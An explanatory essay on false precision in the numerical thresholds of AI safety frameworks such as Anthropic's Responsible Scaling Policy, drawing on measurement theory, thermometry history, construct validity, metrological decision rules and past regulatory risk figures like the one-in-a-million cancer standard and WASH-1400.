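# False precision in numerical thresholds written into AI safety policies

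## What is a numerical threshold, and when is its precision false?

A numerical threshold in an AI safety policy is a stated level of some quantity at which the policy requires somebody to act. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the company will manage catastrophic risks, says it plans to tighten security and monitor its own work more closely once it observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in AI capabilities, which the automation of research could plausibly cause. It is unclear how anyone would know that the pace had doubled.

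Nobody can observe the pace of AI progress directly, so people infer it from test scores and similar evidence, and careful people infer different rates. Anthropic conceded in the July 2026 revision that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", meaning that it is hard to choose something observable to stand for that pace. Yet the number two is exact. This is false precision, which means stating a number more exactly than the definition or the measurement of its quantity can support.

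### Where the numbers appear

Many of these numbers appear in safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, the nonprofit evaluator that introduced the idea of such frameworks. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, levels of model ability that call for stronger safeguards.

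In *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes a two-step "if-then" logic. If a model gains an ability that could enable extreme harm, the developer adds safeguards. A further threshold then determines whether the developer may release the safeguarded model or keep training it.

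Developers publish many of the measurements in system cards, which are reports on a model's tests and safety released with the model. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers its models together and discusses whether the company believes it has crossed any of its thresholds.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, describes these voluntary frameworks as a foundation for California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The California law requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework, including their thresholds, and to comply with it. A number that a company once chose freely can therefore become legally binding. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to define risk tiers that "are measurable". Legislators have also set numbers of their own, notably limits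 on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

### The four parts of a threshold

A speed limit has four parts: a quantity (the vehicle's speed), a number (50 kilometres per hour), a measurement procedure, and an action (a fine). The procedure for turning the speed into a reading specifies who measures it, with what device, how recently the device was calibrated, and under which conditions.

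Anthropic's threshold has three of the four parts. The quantity is the rate of improvement in "aggregate capabilities", and the number is two. The actions are ambitious research projects on security, comprehensive logs of AI development, systematic checks of the models' alignment, and reports open to outside review. The measurement procedure is missing. Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

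Anthropic gave a reason for this gap when it dropped its prespecified tests in October 2024. It argued that fixed tests can miss emerging risks or be stricter than the danger warrants, and that its most accurate tests change too often to write down in advance. In a smaller example, its first policy called for a sixfold buffer, in terms of scaling, between current models and the next danger level before the company had a procedure for establishing one. After a year of trying to apply the buffer, Anthropic (2026) recorded in its log of revisions that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish it, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. Staff relied on observation and rough predictions instead, and the new policy replaced the figure with a request for informal estimates.

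### Precision and accuracy

Accuracy is how close a stated value is to the true one. Precision is how finely the value is stated or, in laboratory usage, how closely repeated measurements agree. A bathroom scale that isn't zeroed may show 71.4 kilograms every morning for a person who weighs 69. That reading is precise in both senses but less accurate than the vaguer "about 70".

Social scientists draw a related distinction between reliability and validity. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies it to Anthropic's first policy. The paper treats the policy as a measurement model, in which the company cannot observe catastrophic risk directly and so infers it from things it can observe, such as test results and the findings of people hired to attack the AI model. The inference is unreliable if different evaluators classify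 the same AI model differently, and invalid if the classification does not track the risk, even when all the evaluators agree.

When a rule makes an action depend on whether something has doubled, somebody has to put 1.9 on one side of the threshold and 2.1 on the other. The roundness of the number two doesn't help with that, although people in conversation understand "double" as an approximation. Anthropic hedges in a similar way when it explains in a footnote that doubling would mean "something like" a certain amount of progress.

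### Three ways for the precision to be false

A threshold may leave its quantity undefined. Until April 2026, Anthropic's policy referred to compressing two years of past AI progress into one. Readers could take that to mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling researchers' productivity, and the company rewrote the passage to make clear that it meant capabilities. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that researchers' labour is only one input to progress, alongside the computing power for experiments and training. On her simple model, doubling overall progress would take a speed-up in labour of roughly four to nine times. So a company whose researchers had only doubled their output would meet the threshold if it referred to productivity but fall well short if it referred to capabilities.

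Even "double" needed a footnote to explain its arithmetic. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and so does the efficiency of the algorithms, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that rate means making two normal years' progress in one. Since the gains multiply, the result is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an eighteenfold one.

Even when people agree on the quantity, different procedures may give different values, which need not mean that anyone has made a mistake. METR studied Anthropic from the inside for eleven weeks in 2026 and estimated how much faster the company's models were improving than before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when the analysis included other companies' models.

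The same thing happens with a single test of a single model. A model may score higher if testers let it reason in writing before it answers, or let it try several times and keep the best attempt. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out such basic techniques. A threshold score means little unless the policy also specifies these testing choices.

The remaining fault is measurement error. Even if everybody accepts the procedure, its margin of error may be wider than the distance between the measurement and the threshold. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's central estimate for Anthropic was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the threshold were two, the true value could be well below or well above it.

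Unlike the other faults, this one depends on how close the reading is to the threshold. A radar gun that errs by three kilometres per hour can show that a driver doing 80 in a 50 zone was speeding, but not that a driver doing 51 was. A threshold can therefore work well for years, while every model is plainly below it, and stop working as models get close to it, which is when people need it. Anthropic described something like this in February 2026. It judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

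The faults also compound. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers the uncertainty within one method of analysis, but not the uncertainty about which method to use or whether the benchmarks capture "aggregate capabilities" at all. The latter is a question of construct validity (the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures). A published margin of error can itself be falsely precise if the quantity it describes is still in dispute.

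### Arbitrary numbers are a different problem

Many countries let people vote at 18. A legislature could have picked 17 or 19 with about as much justification, since nobody's judgement suddenly changes on their 18th birthday. The number is arbitrary but not falsely precise, because a birth certificate establishes a person's age to the day, and two officials who check it will reach the same answer. A speed limit of 50 could likewise have been 45, but drivers still know what 50 means.

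Critics of AI thresholds sometimes confuse arbitrary numbers with falsely precise ones. Anthropic's first policy defined a catastrophe as destruction on a vast scale that an AI model directly causes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. Kasirzadeh objects that the company gave no rigorous justification for those figures, and asks why a threshold should lie at 10,000 deaths rather than 100,000. This is a complaint about arbitrariness. The British government's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage. Those figures are also open to dispute, but after a disaster officials can usually count well enough to apply them. The weak point in Anthropic's definition was the phrase "directly caused", because it is unclear whether deaths count if a model gives a terrorist only some of the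 help he needs.

A number can also be well justified but impossible to apply. Suppose that a country, after thorough debate, settled on a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an AI catastrophe as the most it would tolerate. No one could currently show whether a given model met that limit.

The distinction also affects how developers can game a threshold. Kasirzadeh warns that a developer might lobby for a higher death toll in the definition so that its system lands in a lower risk class. Others can see such lobbying and oppose it. Where the precision is false, a developer can keep the number and choose the measurement procedure that gives the result it wants, which outsiders will find much harder to spot.

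### What the policies put numbers on

The table lists the main quantities, with an example of each and the fault it is most prone to. Several are prone to more than one fault, so the last column is a matter of judgement.

| Quantity | Example | Most exposed to |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^25 operations, in the EU AI Act | Competing procedures: which operations to count |
| Deaths and dollars | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, in Anthropic's 2023 policy | Undefined quantity: what a model "directly caused" |
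| Benchmark score | 50% on a set of programming problems, in the policy of the coding company Magic | Competing procedures: prompts, tools, number of attempts |
| Uplift (how much better people perform a task with a model than without it) | "Meaningful" help to novices, compared with the tools of 2021, in OpenAI's framework | Undefined quantity: how much help is meaningful |
| Task length | Tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, in Anthropic's 2023 policy | Competing procedures: which experts, which tasks |
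| Rate of progress | Double the baseline, in Anthropic's current policy | Error too wide: estimates fall close to two |
| Probability of harm | A maximum chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, from aviation | Error too wide: AI has no comparable record of failures |

Uplift differs from the other thresholds in the table because OpenAI states it in words, and a number appears only when somebody runs a trial. That number depends on which tools the people without the model can use. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares against a world without generative AI, while Anthropic, in its threshold for novel weapons, suggests a world with only the best models of 2023. The same model could show a different uplift against each baseline, and all three baselines get harder to recreate as AI spreads into ordinary software.

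Task length is measured in the hours human experts take, so testers have to find those experts, time them and choose tasks that represent the work in question. The measure still looks more solid because hours are a familiar unit. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

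The thresholds that are easiest to measure tend to be the least relevant to danger. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes training compute as relatively easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, since small models can have harmful abilities and large ones may be benign. Risk thresholds, which state a probability and a size of harm, are the most directly linked to what people fear but the hardest to apply. Most developers have adopted capability thresholds as a compromise. Aviation regulators can limit the chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records of flights and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have no such history for the disasters in their frameworks, and when they assign probabilities to these disasters, the figures often come from asking experts.

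## What must be settled before a measurement can be compared with a threshold?

A company could end most arguments about a threshold by defining it as a score on one named test. Everyone would then know what the number referred to, but they might still doubt that the score had much to do with the danger. Philosophers and scientists have argued for a century about whether a quantity is anything more than the way people measure it. The physicist Percy Bridgman took the most radical position in 1927, arguing that it is nothing more.

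### Defining a quantity by its measurement

Bridgman studied matter under extreme pressure and reached pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him. Every known gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to ask what it meant to state a pressure that no instrument could register. Hasok Chang's *Operationalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009) traces his answer, which was that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". On this view, called operationalism, the length of a table is whatever one finds by laying a ruler along it.

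Nobody can lay rulers to the moon, so astronomers work out its distance from the time light takes to travel there. Because the steps differ, Bridgman accepted the awkward consequence that ruler length and light length are strictly two concepts. People are entitled to use one word for both only because the two methods give the same numbers wherever both are possible. Bridgman also saw that, because the number line is infinitely divisible, people can easily suppose that a physical quantity has a definite value to any number of decimal places, even where no measurement could find it.

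The main objection to operationalism is that it leaves no room for a bad measurement. The philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out that if the method defines the concept, the method is automatically valid. If intelligence is whatever a certain IQ test measures, for example, that test can't be a poor test of intelligence, however silly its questions. Most people think it could be, so they must mean something more by "intelligence". The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that every new method would create a new concept, leaving science with countless kinds of length and temperature instead of a few concepts that appear in simple laws.

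Both objections apply to a threshold set as a score on a named test. The company can apply it exactly, but anyone who asks whether the test includes the right problems is appealing to an idea of the danger that the score was supposed to replace. If the company later revises the test, it has no particular reason to keep the old number.

Bridgman later admitted that his statement went too far, and the psychologists who took up his idea learned to use it more modestly. Edward Tolman measured hunger in rats as the time since their last feeding, without denying that hunger is also a feeling. On this milder reading, an operational definition is a provisional choice of something observable to stand for a quantity, and scientists can replace it if it does so poorly. Anthropic found it difficult to choose such an observable for the pace of AI progress.

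### Thermometers before temperature

If there is more to a quantity than its measurement, somebody has to check the measurement against the quantity. That looks impossible when there is no other way to observe the quantity. The makers of early thermometers had this problem. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman marked his thermometers by his own standard, without reference to anyone else's. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on Chang's book of the same name, reports the complaint.

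Thermometer makers needed fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. Boiling water was an obvious candidate, but when the Royal Society set up a committee on thermometers in 1776, the best thermometers still differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on where water boils, according to *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026). Air pressure explained some of the difference, and how the water boiled seemed to matter too. Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive out the dissolved air. The airless water reached 112.2 °C before it boiled, and then it exploded. Investigators eventually got a more dependable standard by measuring the temperature of the steam, at a stated pressure and in a suitable vessel.

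Even good fixed points did not settle the scale between them. Suppose three thermometers, filled with mercury, alcohol and water, agree at freezing and boiling. When the mercury one reads 50 °C, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26, because the liquids expand differently. To learn which is right, an experimenter would have to know how each liquid's volume depends on the real temperature, which he could not discover without already knowing the real temperature. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means relating to laws).

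De Luc tried to avoid this problem by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, which should come out exactly halfway between the two temperatures. On his scale, where water boiled at 80 degrees, mercury read 38.6 at the calculated halfway point of 40, while alcohol read 33.7, so he chose mercury. But he had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree. John Dalton argued in 1808 that it doesn't, and that mixing water was of little use until somebody settled this.

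In the 1840s the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of one kind agreed with each other when he varied something that should make no difference. He did this without trying to settle which thermometer was true. Mercury thermometers failed the test because their readings depended on the type of glass. According to the NYU slides, when an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer in crystal glass read 360.5 °C and one in ordinary glass read 354 °C. Air thermometers passed, staying within about 0.3 °C of each other even when he filled them with air of different densities. Regnault assumed only that a real property has one value in a given situation, so if instruments of one kind give several values, at least some of them must be wrong.

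Regnault hadn't shown that the air thermometer was right, since thermometers of the same kind can agree with each other and share an error. If two kinds of thermometer had each passed his test but disagreed with each other, his test would have given him no way to choose between them. He did find that the readings of a thermometer filled with another gas differed from the air thermometer's by almost 3 °C at around 320 °C.

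Physicists escaped the circularity gradually, by what Chang calls epistemic iteration. They used an imperfect standard to find rough laws, used those laws to build a better standard, and repeated the process. Henry Cavendish, for example, could measure the freezing point of mercury only by assuming that mercury shrinks regularly until it freezes. Later, Claude Pouillet compared an air thermometer, an electrical one and several alcohol ones, and their readings converged at around −40 °C. Any of them could have been wrong, but such different instruments were unlikely to be wrong by the same amount.

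AI testers can use Regnault's check, which would be cheap to run, but repeating the whole process would be harder. About 150 years passed between Halley's complaint and Regnault's tables, and water's behavior did not change in that time. AI developers replace their models within months, and a model's training data may include the test questions, so what the testers are measuring changes while they are still developing the test.

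### Reliability and validity

Regnault had checked reliability (whether measurements agree) but not validity (whether they measure the right thing). Physicists could eventually use the laws of heat to judge validity, but psychologists have rarely had laws that good.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, worked out how to validate a test when there is no trusted measure to compare it with. An employer can check whether a block puzzle picks out good workers by comparing people's scores with their later work. An anxiety test has no similar check, because even a psychiatrist's rating may be no more accurate than the test. Cronbach and Meehl used the word "construct" for an attribute, such as anxiety, that people assume to lie behind test performance, which is where the term "construct validity" comes from.

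"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" describes a hypothetical test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they learn that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students also dread failing. To decide between these explanations, the investigator looks for results that they predict differently. The scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, and at 0.55 with how badly people think after painful electric shocks. They have almost no correlation with career aims or social class. Only the anxiety explanation fits all of these results. Psychologists now call agreement with other measures of the same thing convergent evidence, and lack of agreement with measures of different things discriminant evidence.

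Such arguments depend on a theory of how the construct relates to other things, some of them observable. Cronbach and Meehl called this web of laws a nomological network, and concluded that people who hold different theories can't validate a test together. If one person takes aggressiveness to mean only open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the evidence that persuades the second person that a test measures aggressiveness will persuade the first that it doesn't, and collecting more data won't help them agree. Two readers of Anthropic's old threshold would have had the same problem if one took AI progress to mean researchers' productivity and the other took it to mean the abilities of models.

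Cronbach and Meehl warned that high internal consistency, where all the questions on a test give similar results, may lower the test's validity. A hundred questions about short Python functions might give a model almost the same score every time and still be a bad guide to whether it can run a research project. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), on the evaluation of AI agents, therefore separates the consistency of the scoring from whether a test covers the full scope of an ability or only the part that is easy to measure.

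The psychologist Samuel Messick took the idea further in 1989, arguing that validity belongs to the conclusions and actions people base on a score rather than to the test itself. A benchmark (a standard set of test questions) may work well for ranking two models and still be a poor basis for deciding whether one of them needs stronger security, so that second use needs its own evidence.

### What AI researchers have made of this

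Jacobs and Wallach (2021), among others, applied these ideas to computing, and Kasirzadeh cites their work in her analysis of Anthropic's policy. Her example of a measurement model is software that estimates an offender's risk of reoffending from factors such as criminal history and drug use. The estimate goes wrong if the records reflect where the police patrol as well as who breaks the law.

Wallach and colleagues (2025) proposed a sequence of steps for measurement, which *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) summarises. People start with a background concept, the loose idea in ordinary use, and turn it into a systematised concept, an explicit definition. They then build an instrument to fit that definition and use it to produce measurements. The order matters because people can't check an instrument against an unwritten definition.

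For the doubling threshold, the background concept is AI progress. The definition might be the yearly growth in the length of task that models can complete, and the instrument would then be a particular set of tasks, with the times human experts took to complete them. Anthropic's policy goes almost straight from this loose concept to a number.

Many benchmarks have a similar gap. According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), their documentation leaves the definition implicit and offers little evidence from individual questions that the score should be interpreted as intended. *The Benchmark Trap* makes the same criticism, citing a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, and concludes that the lack of evidence makes many of them "largely useless". That seems too strong, because an unvalidated benchmark may still measure what its makers intended,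 though a regulator would be unwise to rely on it.

Some researchers have begun to check whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that researchers need to apply the formal models of measurement theory to benchmark results, and that asking benchmark makers for more rigour isn't enough. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) uses item response theory, a method from psychology that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together, to examine 56 benchmarks for convergent and discriminant validity. If two benchmarks both measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the other, and scores on the two should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a test of, say, reading comprehension.

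The last part is probably harder to show for AI. New models tend to beat old ones at nearly everything, so almost any two benchmarks will correlate across a group that includes both. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that the two benchmarks measure the same ability.

### When the definition is too loose

Even a perfect instrument leaves some uncertainty if the quantity it measures is vaguely defined. Metrologists, who study measurement, call this definitional uncertainty (*Measurement in Science*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). For example, people are about a centimetre shorter in the evening than in the morning because the spine compresses during the day, so a person's height has no single true value to the nearest millimetre, even when measured with a laser. The international vocabulary of metrology (VIM) defines a true value as one that is consistent with the definition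 of the quantity, and a loose definition is consistent with many values.

The only way to reduce the uncertainty caused by a loose definition is to tighten the definition, for example from a person's height to their height within an hour of getting up. Testers can do this for a benchmark score by fixing choices such as the prompt and the number of attempts.

Defining some concepts more tightly leaves out part of what people wanted to know. Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt, whose work the same entry describes, give the example of poverty, which has too many aspects to fit on one scale without losing some of its meaning. They therefore recommend that researchers report several measures. "Aggregate capabilities", the quantity in Anthropic's threshold, looks like a similar concept. If it is, there may be no single true rate of progress that could be measured to see whether it had doubled.

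### A rule for readings near the limit

Even if the definition is tight and everyone accepts the test, people still have to decide what to conclude when a reading falls close to the limit. *Evaluation of measurement data* (International Organization of Legal Metrology, 2012), which other measurement bodies know as JCGM 106, sets out standard methods for this. Engineers and inspectors can use them to decide, for example, whether a grocery scale is accurate enough or a factory's waste water contains too much mercury.

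An inspector needs a decision rule, a documented statement of how he will account for measurement uncertainty when he accepts or rejects an item. The simplest rule is to ignore the uncertainty and accept any item whose reading is within the limit. If the reading is almost exactly on the limit, he has about a 50% chance of being wrong whether he accepts or rejects the item.

To do better, he needs the chance that the true value is over the limit. Call the measured value y, the limit T and the standard uncertainty u, which is the standard deviation of the measurement error. Assume that the errors follow the normal distribution (the bell curve) and that he knew next to nothing about the item beforehand. The true value then has a bell curve of its own, centred on y with standard deviation u, and the chance that it exceeds T is about

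1 − Φ((T − y)/u)

(T − y)/u is how many standard uncertainties u the limit T is above the reading y. Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a point that many standard deviations above its centre. Φ(0) is 0.5 because half of the curve lies below the centre, and Φ(1.64) is about 0.95.

For example, suppose a model answers 46 of 100 independent questions correctly, and the limit is a true success rate of 50%. The true success rate is the share the model would get right if testers could ask it every question of that kind. The standard error of a proportion p from n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.46 × 0.54/100), or about 5 percentage points. The model's score is therefore 4 points, or 0.8 standard errors, below the limit. Since Φ(0.8) is about 0.79, there is about a 21% chance that the model's true success rate is over the limit, even though its score is under it.

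A regulator may find 21% too high and want the chance to be at most 5%. The distance from the reading to the limit must then be at least 1.64 standard errors, so that

y ≤ T − 1.64u

The strip between T − 1.64u and T is the guard band. In the example it is about 8 points wide, so the regulator would accept only scores below about 42%. The developer can narrow the band by asking more questions, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of their number. With about 420 questions instead of 100, a score of 46% would pass.

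Police put the guard band on the other side of the limit, since they want strong evidence before they fine anyone. The OIML guide gives the example of a radar gun with a standard uncertainty of 2% on a road with a limit of 100 kilometres per hour. The gun must show about 107 for there to be a 99.9% probability that the driver was speeding. A regulator who wanted to be 95% sure before punishing an AI developer would wait for a score of about 58% on the 100 questions. A score between 42% and 58% would be inconclusive. The mathematics can't determine who should get the benefit of the doubt, and the guide treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision.

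The 21% also depends on the assumptions. If the 100 questions are 20 groups of five near-copies, and the model gets each group entirely right or entirely wrong, the test has only 20 independent questions. The standard error then rises to 11 points and the chance of being over the limit to 36%. If instead a closely related model gave the testers good reason to expect a score of 40%, with a standard uncertainty of 5 points, combining that with the result of the 100 questions gives an estimate of 43% with an uncertainty of 3.5 points, and the chance falls to about 2%. People can argue about these corrections, but they can identify the assumption they disagree on and calculate how much it matters.

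### When the dispute is about which test to use

The OIML guide restricts its methods to quantities defined in enough detail to have an "essentially unique true value". Many AI thresholds are set on quantities that don't meet that condition, and the formula can then give badly wrong results.

Suppose a policy sets its limit at half of the tasks in a professional programmer's work. Three research groups each build a test of 10,000 questions that they regard as a fair sample of that work, and the same model scores 46% on one, 58% on another and 31% on the third. With this many questions, the standard error of each score is about half a point. The formula therefore gives practically no chance that the model is over the limit according to two of the tests, and near certainty that it is over according to the other. Each calculation is correct, but u covers only the sampling error within one test,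 so adding questions would make each group more confident without reducing the disagreement between them.

The choice of test can be treated as another source of random error only if people agree on what the tests are supposed to sample. The three scores average 45%, with a standard deviation of about 13.5 points. Using that standard deviation as u in the formula assumes that the three tests are a random sample from some larger collection of reasonable tests. Nobody has said what belongs in that collection, so there is no agreed u. A critic who thinks that the third group chose unrealistic tasks will drop its test and average the other two, which gives 52%, on the other side of the limit. METR's range of estimates for Anthropic's pace of progress has the same problem, so nobody can read it as an ordinary margin of error.

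The policy could name one of the three tests in advance. There would again be an agreed u, and the formula would work, but only for the score on that test. The other two groups would still think it was the wrong test, and a smaller margin of error wouldn't resolve their objection. They would need evidence of the kind Cronbach and Meehl described, such as whether models that pass the chosen test do well at real programming jobs.

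## Where did regulators' risk numbers come from, and could anyone check them?

Regulators of food, reactors and aircraft have set risk limits far too low to test directly. People had to choose each limit and then find a way to argue that a product met it.

### One in a million

The Delaney Clause, a US law of 1958, allowed no residue of a cancer-causing animal drug in human food. Laboratories can show only that any residue is below the level their method can detect. In 1959, shortly before Thanksgiving, inspectors found traces of a cancer-causing weedkiller in cranberries, and the panic nearly ruined the growers. The federal health department then asked the National Cancer Institute which carcinogens were safe, and at what levels.

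Mantel and Bryan (1961), in *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents*, argued that no experiment can demonstrate absolute safety, so people must first say how much risk they will tolerate. For the sake of argument, they called a dose "virtually safe" if it gave at most one chance in 100 million of cancer. They described this definition as arbitrary, and Mantel later said of the number, "We just pulled it out of a hat."

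They then worked out what it would take to show that a dose was that safe. Suppose that 100 mice receive a dose and none develops a tumour. If each mouse's true risk is P, the chance of this happening is (1 − P)^100. Mantel and Bryan looked for the highest risk that would still leave a 1% chance of seeing no tumours:

(1 − P)^100 = 0.01

The experiment rules out only risks above 4.5%, with 99% assurance. For a large number of mice, n, the limit is about 4.6/n, so showing that a risk is below one in 100 million would take about 460 million mice, all free of tumours. Even that might not work, because in a group that large a few mice would almost certainly develop tumours by chance, and nobody could be sure that the drug wasn't responsible.

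Mantel and Bryan proposed testing higher doses and extrapolating downwards. They expressed each risk as a distance from the centre of a bell curve, and assumed that each tenfold cut in the dose moves the risk one standard deviation further out. A risk of 4.5% lies 1.695 standard deviations below the centre, and a risk of one in 100 million lies 5.612 below it. The gap is 3.917, so the safe dose is found by dividing the tested dose by 10^3.917, which is about 8,300. With 1,000 healthy mice instead of 100, the divisor falls to about 1,000, which gives a manufacturer a reason to run bigger experiments.

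The assumed slope of one standard deviation was cautious. Experiments with antibiotics usually give a slope of about three, and those with poisons ten or more. But nobody can observe the slope at the low doses that matter, and it affected the permitted dose more than the target risk that people later argued about. If Mantel and Bryan had assumed a slope of two, the same 100 mice would have justified a dose about 90 times higher. Relaxing the target from one in 100 million to one in a million would have raised the dose only about sevenfold.

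The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took up the method because it needed to decide how sensitive laboratory tests had to be for residues of diethylstilbestrol, a growth hormone that farmers were giving to cattle. Its 1973 proposal used a lifetime risk of one in 100 million, but the final 1977 rule used one in a million, which the agency called the "maximum lifetime risk that is essentially zero". The FDA had asked the public to comment on the choice of figure, but received only two comments on the rules.

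*The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (Kelly, 1991) traces the history of the 10-6 threshold. Kelly telephoned the White House, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Greenpeace and many others to ask where the number came from. One person told her, "My mind is a complete blank," and none of them could produce a document.

Kelly, a toxicology consultant, objected mainly to how regulators used the one-in-a-million figure after 1977. The FDA had meant it as the level below which it would stop worrying, and had said explicitly that it did not define acceptable residues. Officials dealing with pesticides and hazardous waste kept the number but treated it as the most risk that anyone should bear. Kelly compares this to setting a speed limit of one mile per hour because someone had once decided that a slower car was as good as parked.

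The 1961 paper supports Kelly's account of the number's origin. She also claims that the figure is unsuitable for regular enforcement at waste sites, but that depends mostly on cleanup costs, and an arbitrary limit may still be sensible. She found that the EPA had never formally defined acceptable risk as one in a million. Under its 1990 rules for waste sites, the EPA used that figure as a "point of departure" and generally accepted risks of up to one in 10,000. She also cites a review of 132 federal decisions, which found that agencies in practice tolerated risks of about one in 10,000.

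Nobody could have checked compliance by counting cases. About one American in three develops cancer, so a city of a million people would have some 333,000 cases anyway, and a risk of exactly one in a million would add one more. Officials had to calculate the risk instead, and the quality of their calculations varied. According to Kelly, similar sites ended up with very different cleanup levels, and officials described them all as one in a million.

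### Calculating the chance of a meltdown

Before the 1970s, American nuclear regulators did not put a number on the chance of a serious accident. They made pessimistic assumptions about hypothetical accidents and asked whether the plant's defences would protect the public. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission started a study to estimate the actual risk. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the study, which took three years, involved 60 people and cost about four million dollars. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which succeeded the Atomic Energy Commission as regulator, published the result.

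The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. In a core melt the uranium fuel overheats and melts, which is the only way a large amount of radioactivity could escape. American power plants had by then operated for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year is a reactor-year) without a melt. By Mantel and Bryan's rule, this record could only rule out risks above 4.6/200, or about one in 43 per year. The record was too short to establish a risk as low as one in 20,000, so Rasmussen's team had to calculate it.

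They used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one system to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. Engineers often have records of how frequently pumps and valves fail, even when the whole system has never failed.

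Take an imaginary plant where a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and either of two emergency pumps can cool the fuel. Each pump fails to start one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000, so this route to a melt has a probability of

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000 per year

Now suppose that one time in 1,000 a maintenance crew has left the valves to both pumps shut. The cooling then fails about 1.1 times in 1,000, which makes the melt eleven times as likely. Engineers call this a common cause failure. Analysts calculate the plant's total risk by adding up the probabilities of the routes to a melt they have thought of, so the total can be wrong if they miss a route or a common cause, even if their data on each pump are excellent.

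The study's summary put the uncertainty in its accident probabilities at a factor of five in either direction. For core melts, this would mean a range from one in 4,000 to one in 100,000. The summary also compared reactor accidents with other disasters, and estimated that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite was.

The controversy over these claims led the NRC to appoint a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which included both critics and defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, concluded that the margins of error were "greatly understated", though they could not say by how much. They blamed thin data, faulty statistics and an inability to quantify common-cause failures. They were also not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started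 by people added as little to the risk as the study supposed.

The reviewers also could not tell whether the central estimate was too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had often chosen pessimistic values, and had given operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, as they did during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. These choices raised the estimate, while missing accident routes lowered it, and the reviewers could not tell which effect was larger. Lewis answered "That's exactly right" when the presenter of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television programme *Nuclear Reactors* asked him if this meant that the findings might be right but nobody could measure whether they were.

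People who thought reactors were safer than the study suggested agreed that its error margins were too small. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on critiques by the electricity industry's research institute, argued that the study's average risk was probably 12 times too high. It also found the error bars too small by a factor of 13. After the Lewis review, the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the study's summary and accepted that the original peer review had been inadequate.

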